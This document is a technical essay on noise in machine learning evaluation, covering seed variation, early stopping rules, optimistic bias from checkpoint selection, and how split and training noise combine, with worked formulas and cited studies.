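Models that are almost equally accurate on data like their training data can differ more on other data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimated standard deviation of their true accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects.

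### Recent measurements on language models

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they retrained one configuration of a model with about 35 billion parameters, changing only the seed. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a 1,000-question test. The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew five conclusions they had written down.

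Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe training variation as about twice the usually quoted sampling error, which is ±3.4 points for their test. They seem to be comparing the full range of three runs with the half-width of an interval. The standard deviation across runs was 4.4 points. If ±3.4 is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the ratio of the standard deviation to the standard error is closer to 2.5. But three runs are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely, and the 95% interval for this one is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

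Two of the runs performed almost equally, but the third did badly on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time. Other measurements differed little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged from 132 to 152 words.

Some other recent results are much steadier:

- *MLToolBench* (2026) covers two ways of training a 35-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards). Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the success rate was between 0.6 and 1.0 points. But all the runs started from the same fine-tuned model, so this leaves out any noise from the earlier stage.
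- In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), a standard fine-tuning method got between 52.0% and 52.2% of trivia questions right with three seeds. A more elaborate method ranged from 66.5% to 69.9% with four.

Even small variation between seeds can make it hard to rank models with similar scores. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three pretrained models by their average score after fine-tuning on seven language tasks. Changing the fine-tuning seed moved the averages by 0.4 to 0.6 points, while the models differed by at most 0.3 points under either seed. The same model came first with both seeds, but the other two swapped places.

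Individual answers can also change between runs when accuracy barely does. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Zhou and colleagues measured a standard deviation in accuracy of only 0.24 points, yet two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), the standard deviation of RoBERTa's accuracy on one data set was 2.2 points over ten seeds, but that of its recall (the share of positive examples that the model finds) was 25.6 points, and one run found no positive examples.

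Some conclusions hold despite seed noise. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a small Llama model whose harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. Fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of the effect was clear despite the uncertainty about its size.

### Failed runs and the shape of the distribution

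A standard deviation describes the spread well if the scores roughly follow a normal distribution. Coakley and Gundersen tested whether they do, using 100 seeds per experiment. For image classifiers, 12 of 28 distributions departed from the normal shape, mostly mildly. For models that forecast time series, 59 of 94 did, and these models also had nearly three times as many unusually bad runs. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), only about 32% of the distributions showed no significant departure. Among the rest, some were lopsided and others had two peaks.

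The distribution of scores across seeds can have two peaks when some runs succeed and others fail. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a case where about 40% of training runs scored near 0.09 and 60% near 0.80. The evidence for two peaks came from only ten seeds, and one of the two statistical tests was inconclusive by the usual standard (p = 0.07). If the pattern is real, the mean is about 0.52, a score that hardly any run would get. A developer who trained with three seeds would have a 22% chance of seeing all three succeed, and would then see a small standard deviation and no sign that other seeds fail.

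Variation between seeds can also distort comparisons between model sizes. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) shows that when larger models succeed on more seeds, the most common score can jump from failure to success while the mean rises gradually. A developer who trains each size once could easily mistake a steady increase in the chance of success for a sudden new ability.

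## What does early stopping add to the noise?

Even with the training data and seed fixed, changing the stopping set can change which checkpoint from the training run becomes the final model. The error measured on the stopping set at that checkpoint also tends to be lower than the model's true error.

### How stopping rules work

The usual rule has one adjustable number, called the patience. The program works like this:

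1. After each epoch, it measures the average loss on the stopping set.
2. If the loss is the lowest so far, it saves a copy of the weights and sets a counter to zero.
3. If not, it adds one to the counter.
4. When the counter reaches the patience, for example ten epochs, it ends training.
5. It restores the saved weights and throws away the later ones.

If the patience is too short, a brief rise in the loss can end training before the loss reaches its lowest point. A long patience uses more computing time and gives the program more checkpoints to choose from. Hines and Hines (2026) point out in *ScoreStop* that patience has no natural scale, so the same value can have different effects with different data sets, sample sizes, loss measures and learning rates.

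Hines and Hines propose a statistical test instead, for models that grow by adding one small decision tree at a time. For each of the $m$ validation examples, let $g_i$ be the rate at which its loss changes as the program starts to add the next tree. The statistic

$$T = \frac{m\,\bar g^{\,2}}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_i g_i^2}$$

compares the average change with its own sampling noise. If the current model is already the best possible one, $T$ exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of large samples. A small value means that the validation data give no clear sign that another tree would help. In their experiments, this rule was competitive with rules that watch the loss.

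Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, compared 14 stopping rules from three families. Let $E_{tr}(t)$ and $E_{va}(t)$ be the errors on the training set and the stopping set after epoch $t$, and $E_{opt}(t)$ the lowest stopping-set error up to that epoch. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current error exceeds the lowest one:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

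- $GL_\alpha$ ends training as soon as $GL(t) > \alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, this happens when the error is more than 2% above its lowest value.
- $PQ_\alpha$ tolerates a larger rise while the training error is still falling quickly. It measures progress over the last $k$ epochs as $P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right)$, with the minimum taken over the same epochs, and ends training when $GL(t)/P_k(t) > \alpha$.
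- $UP_s$ ends training when the stopping-set error has gone up $s$ times in a row, however slightly, with checks every $k$ epochs.

Prechelt used $k=5$. All the rules return the weights with the lowest stopping-set error, so they differ only in how long they let training run.

### Prechelt's experiment

Prechelt shows a real validation error curve that, unlike the smooth fall and rise textbooks usually draw, has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. Its lowest point is at epoch 205. Stopping soon after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, would have saved about six sevenths of the training time and ended with a validation error only 1.1% higher.

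Prechelt expected the true error to differ by the same 1.1%, reasoning that the validation error is an unbiased estimate. That is true for an epoch fixed in advance, but not for epoch 205, which was singled out because its validation error was the lowest, probably in part by luck.

To compare the rules, Prechelt trained small networks on 12 data sets of 214 to 7,200 examples. He made three random splits of each data set, using half the examples for training, a quarter for stopping and a quarter for testing. On each split, he trained 12 arrangements of hidden units three times each, twice with linear outputs and once with S-shaped outputs. This gave 24 architectures, counting the type of output, and 1,296 runs. He applied every rule to every run, so the differences between rules are not due to testing them on different seeds or splits.

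Slower rules gave slightly better networks. The average test error was 3.5% lower with the slow rule $PQ_3$ than with the fastest rule, $UP_2$, but training took four times as long. In 59% of runs, $UP_2$ reached the lowest stopping-set error found by any of the rules, while $PQ_3$ did so in 80%. *Early Stopping*, Prechelt's practical guide based on the same runs, therefore recommends fast rules unless an improvement of this size is worth the extra time.

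These figures come from networks that are tiny by today's standards, trained with a single algorithm. They also don't measure how much a result would change with a different stopping set, because Prechelt compared the stopping rules, not the noise within each one.

### How a limited stopping set moves the chosen epoch

A simple model shows how large this noise can be. Suppose that near its minimum the true error follows a parabola,

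$$R(t) = R^* + \frac{c}{2}(t-t^*)^2,$$

where $t^*$ is the best epoch, $R^*$ the error at that epoch, and $c$ the curvature, which is large if the error rises steeply on either side.

The error on the stopping set differs from the true error in two ways. Its examples may be easier or harder than average, which moves the whole curve up or down by some amount $b$ and leaves the position of the minimum unchanged. They may also happen to favour earlier or later checkpoints. From one epoch to the next, a model starts to get some examples right and others wrong, and in a small sample the balance between them can differ from the balance in the whole population. The model represents this as a random slope $a$, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$:

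$$V(t) = R^* + b + \frac{c}{2}(t-t^*)^2 + a(t-t^*).$$

The program keeps the checkpoint where $V$ is lowest. Setting the derivative $c(t-t^*) + a$ to zero gives the chosen epoch,

$$\hat t = t^* - \frac{a}{c}.$$

Putting $\hat t$ back into the two curves gives

$$R(\hat t) = R^* + \frac{a^2}{2c}, \qquad V(\hat t) = R^* + b - \frac{a^2}{2c}.$$

Whether the slope is positive or negative, the true error rises by $a^2/(2c)$ and the reported minimum falls by the same amount. Over many stopping sets, $a^2$ averages $s^2$ and $b$ averages zero. On average, early stopping therefore raises the true error by $s^2/(2c)$, and the reported error is too low by $s^2/c$. This gap is a form of selection optimism, the amount by which a score looks too good because the same data were used to choose what is scored.

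If $c = 0.0002$, a checkpoint ten epochs away from the best one has an error rate one percentage point higher. If $s = 0.001$, random variation in the stopping set typically tilts the curve by 0.1 points per epoch. With these values, the chosen epoch has a standard deviation of $0.001/0.0002 = 5$ epochs. True error increases by 0.0025 on average, or a quarter of a point, and the average gap between reported and true error is 0.005, or half a point. A stopping set that tilts the curve by two standard deviations moves the choice by ten epochs. The chosen model's true error is then one point higher than the best checkpoint's, and its reported error is two points lower than its true error.

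A larger stopping set reduces all of these effects. Mahsereci, Lassner and colleagues (2017), in *Early Stopping without a Validation Set*, use the standard approximation that the sampling variances of a loss and its gradient are inversely proportional to the number of examples. The slope $a$ is the error in the gradient along the path of training, so four times as many stopping examples would halve $s$. The spread of the chosen epoch would also halve, and the loss in true error and the gap would each fall to a quarter of their size.

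### How stopping can favour the wrong setting

Suppose a developer compares two hyperparameter settings with the same best error $R^*$ and the same $s$. The flat setting has curvature $c = 0.0002$, as before, and the sharp setting has $c = 0.0008$, four times as large. The sharp setting's chosen epoch varies by only 1.25 epochs. Its loss in true error is 0.0006 and its gap is 0.00125, each a quarter of the flat setting's value.

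If the developer ranks the settings by their lowest stopping-set errors, the flat one appears better by 0.0019 on average, because chance lowers its minimum more. Its models are actually worse by 0.0019 on average, because early stopping misses its best epoch by more. The offset $b$ cancels if both settings use the same stopping set, but this bias does not. Averaging over more seeds or splits does not remove it either, because it shifts the average itself. Scoring both settings on a separate comparison set would show the true order, given enough data.

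This bias gives one setting a false advantage only if the settings' curves really differ in shape or in how much the stopping set tilts them. A lower curvature per epoch is not enough. If halving the learning rate only made training take twice as many epochs to pass through the same models, $c$ would fall to a quarter and $s$ to a half. The chosen epoch would vary twice as much, but $s^2/c$, and therefore the bias, would stay the same.

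The choice of checkpoint can also distort comparisons for reasons other than sampling noise. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026) examines programs that look for attacks in records of computer activity, using ten trained models of each type. Graph neural networks had a large advantage over linear models when each run kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on harmless validation data, but the averages were much closer when every run kept its final checkpoint. The lowest-loss rule had selected the first checkpoint evaluated for six of the linear models. A low loss on harmless activity evidently did not mean that a model was good at detecting attacks, and selecting checkpoints this way hurt the linear models much more than the graph neural networks.

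### Where the parabola fails

The approximation holds only near the minimum and treats the tilt as constant. Prechelt's curve with 16 local minima shows that the error also jumps up and down between checkpoints. These jumps give the program more chances to find a value that is low by luck, so the gap can be larger than $s^2/c$. The parabola also doesn't account for a short patience, which can end training at a local minimum before the program has computed the rest of the curve. If the program stops on one measure and the developer reports another, such as loss and accuracy, the formulas for $R(\hat t)$ and $V(\hat t)$ no longer mirror each other. The model also treats the training run as fixed, although another seed could lead to a different $t^*$.

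For linear models, there is a more exact account. In 1995, Dodier, in *Geometry of Early Stopping in Linear Networks*, treated training as a continuous movement of the weights in the direction that reduces the training error fastest. If $\nabla E_t$ and $\nabla E_v$ are the gradients of the training and stopping-set errors, the stopping-set error changes at the rate

$$\frac{dE_v}{dt} = -\nabla E_t \cdot \nabla E_v.$$

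The loss on the stopping set stops falling where its gradient is perpendicular to the gradient of the training loss. The weights where this happens usually form an ellipsoid, which passes through the weights that fit the training set best and those that fit the stopping set best. Training stops where the path of the weights meets this ellipsoid.

Dodier then kept the training path fixed and worked out which stopping sets would end training at a given point on it. To a good approximation, they are the sets whose own best-fitting weights lie on a particular plane. The probability of stopping at that point is the probability that a set's best-fitting weights fall in a thin slice around the plane. The most probable stopping point is the point on the path with the lowest true error, whether the stopping set is small or infinite. With a small set, the stopping points scatter around it, which raises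 the expected error, as in the parabola.

But unlike the parabola, a training run has a beginning and an end. In one simulation with 20 training examples, Dodier drew 1,000 stopping sets of 20 examples each for the same run. With 701 of them, training stopped partway through the run. With another 288, the error on the stopping set rose from the start, so early stopping would have returned the untrained model. With the remaining 11, the error never rose. Dodier warns that results for linear models may not carry over to networks whose loss has several local minima.

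### Stopping and scoring on the same examples

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how misleading a checkpoint's score can be when the same examples are used to select and score it. They used 75 fine-tuning runs of language models, each with 10 to 31 checkpoints. For each run, they randomly split the evaluation questions in half 200 times, each time choosing the most accurate checkpoint on one half and scoring it on both.

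On the half of the questions used to choose a checkpoint, the selected checkpoint was 1.33 percentage points more accurate than the final one. On the other half, it was 0.05 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain came from measuring accuracy on the same questions used to choose the checkpoint, even though each half contained between 250 and 2,000 questions.

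The effect can be much larger when the stopping set is very small. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, describes training runs whose peaks were picked on 36 questions. The same checkpoints scored 7 to 11 points lower on 500 samples. An accuracy near 50% on 36 questions has a standard error of 8.3 points, so a checkpoint could easily score several points too high by chance. The version of the method that had looked best was still the best on the larger set, but the differences between neighbouring checkpoints had been smaller than the noise.

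*Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2026) describes a way to measure how this optimism depends on the number of checkpoints. The experimenters saved 80 checkpoints per run and limited the choice to 1, 5, 10, 20, 40 or all 80 of them. They picked the best checkpoint on each of two pools of data and scored both checkpoints on both pools. They measured the optimism as the average score on the pool used for choosing minus the average score on the other pool. This difference can never be negative, because the checkpoint chosen on a pool is the best one there. Whether a positive value is evidence of a problem therefore depends on its size.

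A worst-case guarantee also has to allow for the choice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) includes an exercise on this. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality (a general limit on how far an average can stray from its expected value) implies that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true error rate exceeds the rate on $m$ validation examples by no more than

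$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

If the program keeps the best of $T$ checkpoints, the limit has to hold for all of them at once, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(T/\delta)$. With 500 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit rises from 5.5 points for one model to 8.7 points for the best of 100. The actual overestimate is usually much smaller, because neighbouring checkpoints make mostly the same mistakes, which leaves fewer independent chances of a high score by luck.

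Some researchers choose the checkpoint on the test set. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports that most earlier studies of learning from wrongly labelled data give either the best test accuracy of any epoch or the average over the last few epochs. The best-epoch figure has the full upward bias that comes from picking the highest of many test scores. Averaging the last few epochs avoids picking a lucky one, but leaves open which checkpoint a developer should use.

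*Where the Numbers Come From* examines why 40 models of one kind scored better when their checkpoints were chosen on the test data. One possible reason was that all of them had trained for too long. To check this, each model's epoch was chosen by the average test score of the other 39. This recovered less than half of the advantage. The rest came from picking a different epoch for each model, which would be impossible without seeing that model's test results.

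### What the stopping set costs in training data

The examples in the stopping set do not help fit the model. Amari, Murata and colleagues, in *Statistical Theory of Overtraining*, calculated whether early stopping is worth the loss of these examples when data are plentiful. They considered a network with $d$ parameters and $n$ examples, and assumed that some choice of weights describes the data perfectly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. If training on all the data runs to the end, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by about $d/(2n)$.

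Even a developer who knew the best moment to stop would gain very little. On average, stopping then would reduce the excess loss by as much as removing half a parameter, which is 0.5% for $d = 100$. This is because in a space with many dimensions, the training path is usually almost perpendicular to the line between its end point and the true weights, so no earlier point on the path is much closer to the true weights than the end point.

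In practice, the developer does not know the best moment and has to hold back a fraction $r$ of the data to find it. The excess loss is then about

$$\frac{2d-1}{4(1-r)n} + \frac{1}{4rn}.$$

The first term grows as the training set shrinks, and the second grows as the stopping set shrinks. For large $d$, the best fraction of the data to hold back is $r \approx 1/\sqrt{2d}$, or 7% for 100 parameters. The excess loss is then about 14% higher than it would be after training on all the data without early stopping. With the more usual fifth of the data held back, the formula gives an increase of 27%.

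In simulations with a network of 108 parameters, early stopping clearly helped when there were fewer than about 30 examples per parameter, but not when there were more. Modern fine-tuning usually has far fewer examples per parameter than that. On the smallest task in Dodge and colleagues' experiments, BERT-large had more than 100,000 parameters for every training example. The theory is thus a reason to avoid early stopping where data are abundant relative to the model, but it has little bearing on most neural networks in use today.

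Developers can use the stopping set only to find a good training length and then retrain on all the data, including the stopping set, as Prechelt recommends for real applications. The chosen length is still noisy, however, and the best length for the larger training set may be different.

Mahsereci and colleagues avoid the stopping set altogether. Their rule compares the gradient of the training loss with its sampling noise. If $g_k$ is the gradient for parameter $k$ and $\hat\sigma_k^2$ its estimated variance across individual examples, the rule ends training when

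$$\frac{n}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{g_k^2}{\hat\sigma_k^2} < 1,$$

which means that the gradient has become about as small as it would be by chance if the true gradient were zero. All the data can then go into fitting. The stopping time still depends on which training examples the developer happened to collect, but there is no second sample to add its own noise.

### Does choosing a checkpoint beat keeping the last one?

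Chang and colleagues also tested how much checkpoint selection helps on new questions. The best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points in accuracy, so the choice could matter. For 60 runs on mathematics problems, covering 19 combinations of model, data and training method, they used between 32 and about 310 validation examples to choose a checkpoint and compared it with the run's final checkpoint.

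They tried three ways of choosing a checkpoint. The first takes the checkpoint with the most correct answers. The second doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and takes the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer to each question across all checkpoints. The third takes the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which measures how improbable the words of a reference answer are under the model.

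| Way of choosing | Difference from final checkpoint, 32 examples | Difference from final checkpoint, about 310 examples | 95% interval for about 310 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | −0.31 points | +0.01 points | −0.33 to +0.35 |
| Most agreement | −0.14 points | +0.15 points | −0.08 to +0.37 |
| Lowest validation loss | −0.75 points | −0.70 points | −1.37 to −0.09 |

More validation data helped when the choice of checkpoint depended on the generated answers. For selection by accuracy, going from 32 to about 310 examples improved the result by 0.32 points, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.56. But even with all the examples, Chang and colleagues could not establish any gain over keeping the last checkpoint. They rightly treat this as an open question, not as proof that the methods are equal. Judging from the intervals, any average gain in these runs was probably well under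 half a point.

The comparison also somewhat favors checkpoint selection, because both approaches used the same trained models. A developer who always keeps the last checkpoint doesn't need the 310 examples for choosing and could train on them instead.

Choosing by validation loss was worse than keeping the last checkpoint, and more data barely helped. This points to bias more than noise. The loss on reference answers and the accuracy of the model's own answers can change differently during training, so measuring the loss more precisely still leads to the wrong checkpoint. The result may not apply to other kinds of model. *Don't stop me now* (2026) compares choosing by loss with choosing by accuracy and similar measures, and Chang and colleagues cite it as evidence for choosing by loss with smaller classifiers.

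Chang and colleagues repeated the test on 12 new runs with commonsense questions, this time fixing the procedure before training. With 1,024 validation questions, selection by accuracy was 0.09 points better than the last checkpoint (interval −0.06 to 0.22), and selection by loss was 0.96 points worse. These are averages, and results varied between configurations. In the mathematics runs, selection by accuracy beat the last checkpoint in 9 of the 19 combinations and did worse in 10. All of these runs were fairly short, with at most 756 training steps. The last checkpoint would compare much less well in a run that continued until it overfitted badly.

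### When early stopping does little harm

The chosen epoch can vary a lot without much effect on the validation score. Tanveer, Mostajo-Radji and Wang (2026), in *A Discrete Generative Model of Neuronal Spiking Activity on Microelectrode Arrays*, trained the last stage of a model of brain-tissue activity with four seeds and a patience of 40 epochs. The best epochs were 24, 35, 56 and 80. The validation score, which measures how highly the model ranks the correct pattern, varied by only 0.0015 around an average of 0.213. Tanveer and colleagues conclude that early stopping was picking "a plateau and not a lucky checkpoint". In terms of the parabola, the curve was so flat that missing the best epoch by dozens of epochs barely changed the score.

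The validation scores were less useful for choosing between seeds. When the model used its own earlier predictions, as it would in practice, its scores varied by 0.0030 between seeds, and the run with the second-highest validation score came last. But this stage of training improved scores by about 0.015, far more than the differences between seeds.

Early stopping also saves computing time by ending training once the model has stopped improving. It acts as a form of regularisation too, limiting how closely the model can fit the quirks of its training data. For linear models, this effect is closely related to that of the penalty used in ridge regression.

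The parabola example shows when these benefits outweigh the noise. With $c = 0.0002$, training for 20 epochs too long raises the true error by 0.04, 16 times the average loss of 0.0025 from a noisy stopping set. A fixed number of epochs does better than early stopping only if it is within five epochs of the best one. Few developers know the best epoch that precisely before training, and it can differ for every learning rate and network width. Giving every setting the same number of epochs would favour the settings that suit that number.

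## How do the sources of noise combine?

A single score depends on both the random data split and the random seed, and so does early stopping. The law of total variance gives an exact way to divide the variance of such a score.

Imagine training one hyperparameter setting on a great many splits, with a great many seeds on each. Let $Y$ be the score of one run, $D$ the split and $\mu$ the average of all the scores. Let $m(D)$ be the average score over seeds on split $D$. The distance of any score from $\mu$ is the sum of two steps:

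$$Y - \mu = \big(m(D) - \mu\big) + \big(Y - m(D)\big).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging gives the variance. The cross term disappears, because on each split the distances from that split's own average cancel out. What remains is

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}_D\big(m(D)\big) + \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid D)\big].$$

The first term is split noise and the second is training noise. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) applies the same identity to a network's predictions instead of its scores, to separate variance due to the training sample from variance due to randomness in optimisation.

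In *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, O'Connell and Speiser (2026) separate two sources of split noise: which examples the developer collected, and how a random division assigns them to parts. They prove that $k$-fold cross-validation, unlike repeated random splitting, removes the second source to a first approximation, because it tests every example equally often. Their theory leaves out training noise, since it holds seeds fixed or averages over them.

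### A running example

In this example, a developer measures the accuracy of one hyperparameter setting on a held-out fifth of the data. The numbers are invented, and the variances are in squared percentage points.

- The split effect, $m(D)-\mu$, has a standard deviation of 2.0 points and so a variance of 4.0.
- Training noise has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.4 comes from stopping. If every run ended at the same epoch, 0.6 would remain.
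- The effects of two random splits of the same data have a correlation of 0.2, because the splits overlap.

Given the correlation, $0.2 \times 4.0 = 0.8$ of the split variance comes from the data set as a whole, and the other 3.2 comes from how the developer happened to divide it.

| What the developer averages | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 4.0 + 1.0 = 5.0 | 2.24 points |
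| Ten seeds on one split | 4.0 + 1.0/10 = 4.1 | 2.02 points |
| Ten splits with one seed each | 4.0 × (0.2 + 0.8/10) + 1.0/10 = 1.22 | 1.10 points |

Running nine more seeds on the same split barely helps, because all ten runs share the same split effect. Using a different split for each of the ten runs halves the standard deviation. Removing the stopping noise would make little difference here. If stopping at a fixed epoch left the split effect unchanged, the standard deviation would be 2.14 points for one run, 2.01 for ten seeds on one split and 1.09 for ten splits.

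In both cases, the standard error estimated from the spread among the ten scores is too small. Ten seeds on one split have a standard deviation of about 1.0, which gives an estimate of $1.0/\sqrt{10} = 0.32$ points, less than a sixth of the true 2.02. Scores from ten splits vary around their own average with a variance of $5.0 - 0.8 = 4.2$, which gives an estimate of $\sqrt{4.2/10} = 0.65$ points. This is closer to the true 1.10 but still too small because the splits share the same data.

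*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) used one seed to control both the training of a planning system and the choice of held-out problems. Each domain had only five to ten problems, and two of the three seeds happened to hold out the same ones. The scores with these two seeds differed by 1.5 points, while switching to the third seed, which held out other problems, changed the score by 11.0 points. These are single differences, not estimates of a standard deviation, but they show that treating the three runs as three independent splits would be misleading.

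### Why the shares do not add up

The epoch that early stopping chooses depends on both the split, which determines the stopping set, and the seed, which determines the training path. If a run's true error dips slightly at epoch 40, early stopping may select that checkpoint with one stopping set and a much later one with another. Statisticians call an effect that depends on the combination of two factors an interaction.

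Let $V_{\text{split}}$ be the variance of the split effect, $V_{\text{seed}}$ the variance from seeds that are better or worse on every split, and $V_{\text{both}}$ the variance from interactions. With splits and seeds drawn independently,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = V_{\text{split}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{both}}.$$

A developer who keeps the split fixed and changes the seed measures $V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{both}}$, on average over splits. Changing the split with the seed fixed measures $V_{\text{split}} + V_{\text{both}}$, so adding the two results counts the interaction, $V_{\text{both}}$, twice.

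In the running example, suppose that no seed is better than another on average across splits, so that $V_{\text{seed}} = 0$ and all the training noise is interaction. Changing only the seed gives a variance of 1.0, and changing only the split gives 5.0. These add up to 6.0, but the total variance is 5.0, because both figures include the interaction. Summers and Dinneen found an extreme case of this, in which initial weights, data order and the other sources each produced almost as much variation alone as all of them did together.

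The law of total variance avoids the double counting by taking the sources in a chosen order. Averaging over seeds within each split first assigns 4.0 to the split and 1.0 to training. Averaging over splits for each seed first would assign nothing to the seed and 5.0 to the split. Both decompositions are exact, but the first counts the 0.4 from stopping as training noise and the second counts it as split noise. The claim that early stopping causes 8% of the variance is therefore incomplete without stating what the experimenter held fixed.

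The stopping set can also affect every seed in the same way. If its examples happen to favour early checkpoints, all the runs on that split will stop too soon. This is part of the split effect, and the running example includes it in the 4.0 without listing it separately. In Raste and colleagues' pipeline, where the training seed picks the stopping examples, it would count as training noise instead.

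Their measurements also show that the proportions in the running example are plausible. For neural networks on their four data sets, the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the scores) was 1.8 to 4.4 times as large across 50 splits with one seed as across 50 seeds on one split. If the scores are roughly normal, the variance was 3 to 20 times as large. The corresponding ratio in the running example is 5.0 to 1.0, because changing the split also changes the training luck.

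### 2,523 resamplings of the stock market

In the 1990s, LeBaron and Weigend's *Evaluating Neural Network Predictors by Bootstrapping* compared split noise with training noise in networks all trained with early stopping. The networks predicted each day's trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange from the volume, returns and volatility of the previous three days. The data covered about 6,200 days from 1962 to 1987.

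For each run, they drew a test set of 1,500 days with replacement and removed those days from the pool. They took another 1,500 days as the stopping set and trained on the rest. They chose the network's size (two to six hidden units), learning rate, batch size and initial weights at random. They trained the network past its best point and recorded the test error at the epoch with the lowest error on the stopping set. Their error measure was $1-R^2$, where $R$ is the correlation between forecast and outcome. It was typically about 0.5, so the forecasts explained about half of the variance in trading volume.

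They repeated this 2,523 times, with a new split and a new network each time. Then they trained 697 random networks on one split. The errors of the 697 networks varied much less than those of the 2,523 runs.

The spread was narrow even though the 697 networks differed in hyperparameters as well as in seed. LeBaron and Weigend found no significant correlation between performance and any of the quantities they had drawn at random, and concluded that there was probably little hope in fine-tuning the networks for this series. A developer who tuned the network's size and learning rate on one split would have been choosing among differences much smaller than the effect of drawing another split.

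They also fitted a linear model on each of the 2,523 splits, and its error had a correlation of 0.936 with the network's error. The linear model has no seed, so its error changes only with the split. Its error accounts for $0.936^2$, or 88%, of the variance in the network's error, so training noise and the random choice of hyperparameters together account for at most 12%.

The networks' error was on average only 0.4% lower than the linear model's, though LeBaron and Weigend had hoped for a clear improvement. They divided the network's error by the linear model's on each split, and the ratios had a mean of 0.996 and a standard deviation of 0.016. On a single split, the network's error could easily be a few percent lower or higher than the linear model's. If the ratios follow a normal distribution, the network had the lower error on about 60% of the splits.

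They call this small advantage significant, with a $t$ statistic of 12.6. The statistic is the average advantage divided by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{0.004}{0.016/\sqrt{2523}} \approx 12.6.$$

But the $\sqrt{2523}$ is correct only if the resamplings are independent, and they aren't, because they all reuse the same 6,200 days. Four times as many resamplings would double $t$ without adding any data. A rough correction is to use Nadeau and Bengio's approximation that the correlation between random splits equals the test fraction, here about 0.24. The standard error then cannot fall below $0.016\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.008$, however many resamplings there are, which makes $t$ about 0.5. The approximation is for average errors, not ratios of errors, so this value of $t$ is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem.

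The advantage also reverses when error is measured by squared forecast errors. The average ratio was then 1.003, with a standard deviation of 0.020, and the same faulty calculation would give a $t$ of 7.5 in favour of the linear model. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because squared error counts forecasts being too high or too low by a constant amount, which $1-R^2$ ignores. But neither is good evidence that one model would do better on new data from the same market.

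LeBaron and Weigend also fitted the linear model on more data. They used the training and validation sets together, about 4,900 days, whereas they fitted the network's weights on about 3,400 of those days and used the other 1,500 only to decide when to stop training. Since a linear model doesn't need a stopping set, this is a fair comparison of whole procedures, but it is a less fair test of whether the series contains nonlinear patterns, because a network trained on all 4,900 days might have found more of them.

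LeBaron and Weigend (1997) report in *A Bootstrap Evaluation of the Effect of Data Splitting*, a later version of the work, that the early-stopped network was very close to a linear model on every split. Early stopping may have contributed to this. Networks of this kind usually start with small weights, which make the hidden units respond almost linearly, and a short training run may not change those weights much.

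### 200 seeds for every source

Bouthillier and colleagues measured the sources of noise one at a time on five tasks:

- classifying small photographs
- marking the objects in larger photographs pixel by pixel
- judging with BERT whether a film review is positive
- judging with BERT whether one sentence follows from another
- predicting how strongly fragments of protein bind to a molecule of the immune system

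For each source, they trained 200 times, changing only that source's seed. To vary the data, they drew the training examples with replacement and tested on examples left out of the draw.

Data sampling was the largest source of variance. The initial weights usually caused less than half as much, and about the same amount as the order of the examples. The effect of hyperparameter choice was measured by running 20 independent searches with each of three search methods, with up to 200 trials per search. On average, hyperparameter choice caused about as much variance as the initial weights.

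Bouthillier and colleagues warn that these figures do not add up to the total variance, because the contributions are not independent. For example, they held the training seeds fixed when they measured the variance from data sampling, so that figure includes any interaction between the data and those seeds.

### Why more randomness can give a steadier average

Most researchers who repeat a training run change only the initial weights. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend randomising as many sources of noise as possible, even when the aim is a precise average. They base this on the variance of an average of correlated scores.

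Suppose an experiment consists of $k$ runs that share some choices, such as the split, and draw the others afresh. Across many such experiments, each with its own shared choices, let $V$ be the variance of a single score and $\rho$ the correlation between two scores from the same experiment. The formula for averaging scores from several splits applies here too, with $\rho V$ as the covariance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{V}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho V.$$

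Bouthillier and colleagues write $V$ as a variance given the shared choices. Taken literally, that would make the correlation zero, because the runs share no randomness once those choices are fixed. The formula works for variation between experiments with different shared choices, which they measured by repeating each experiment 20 times.

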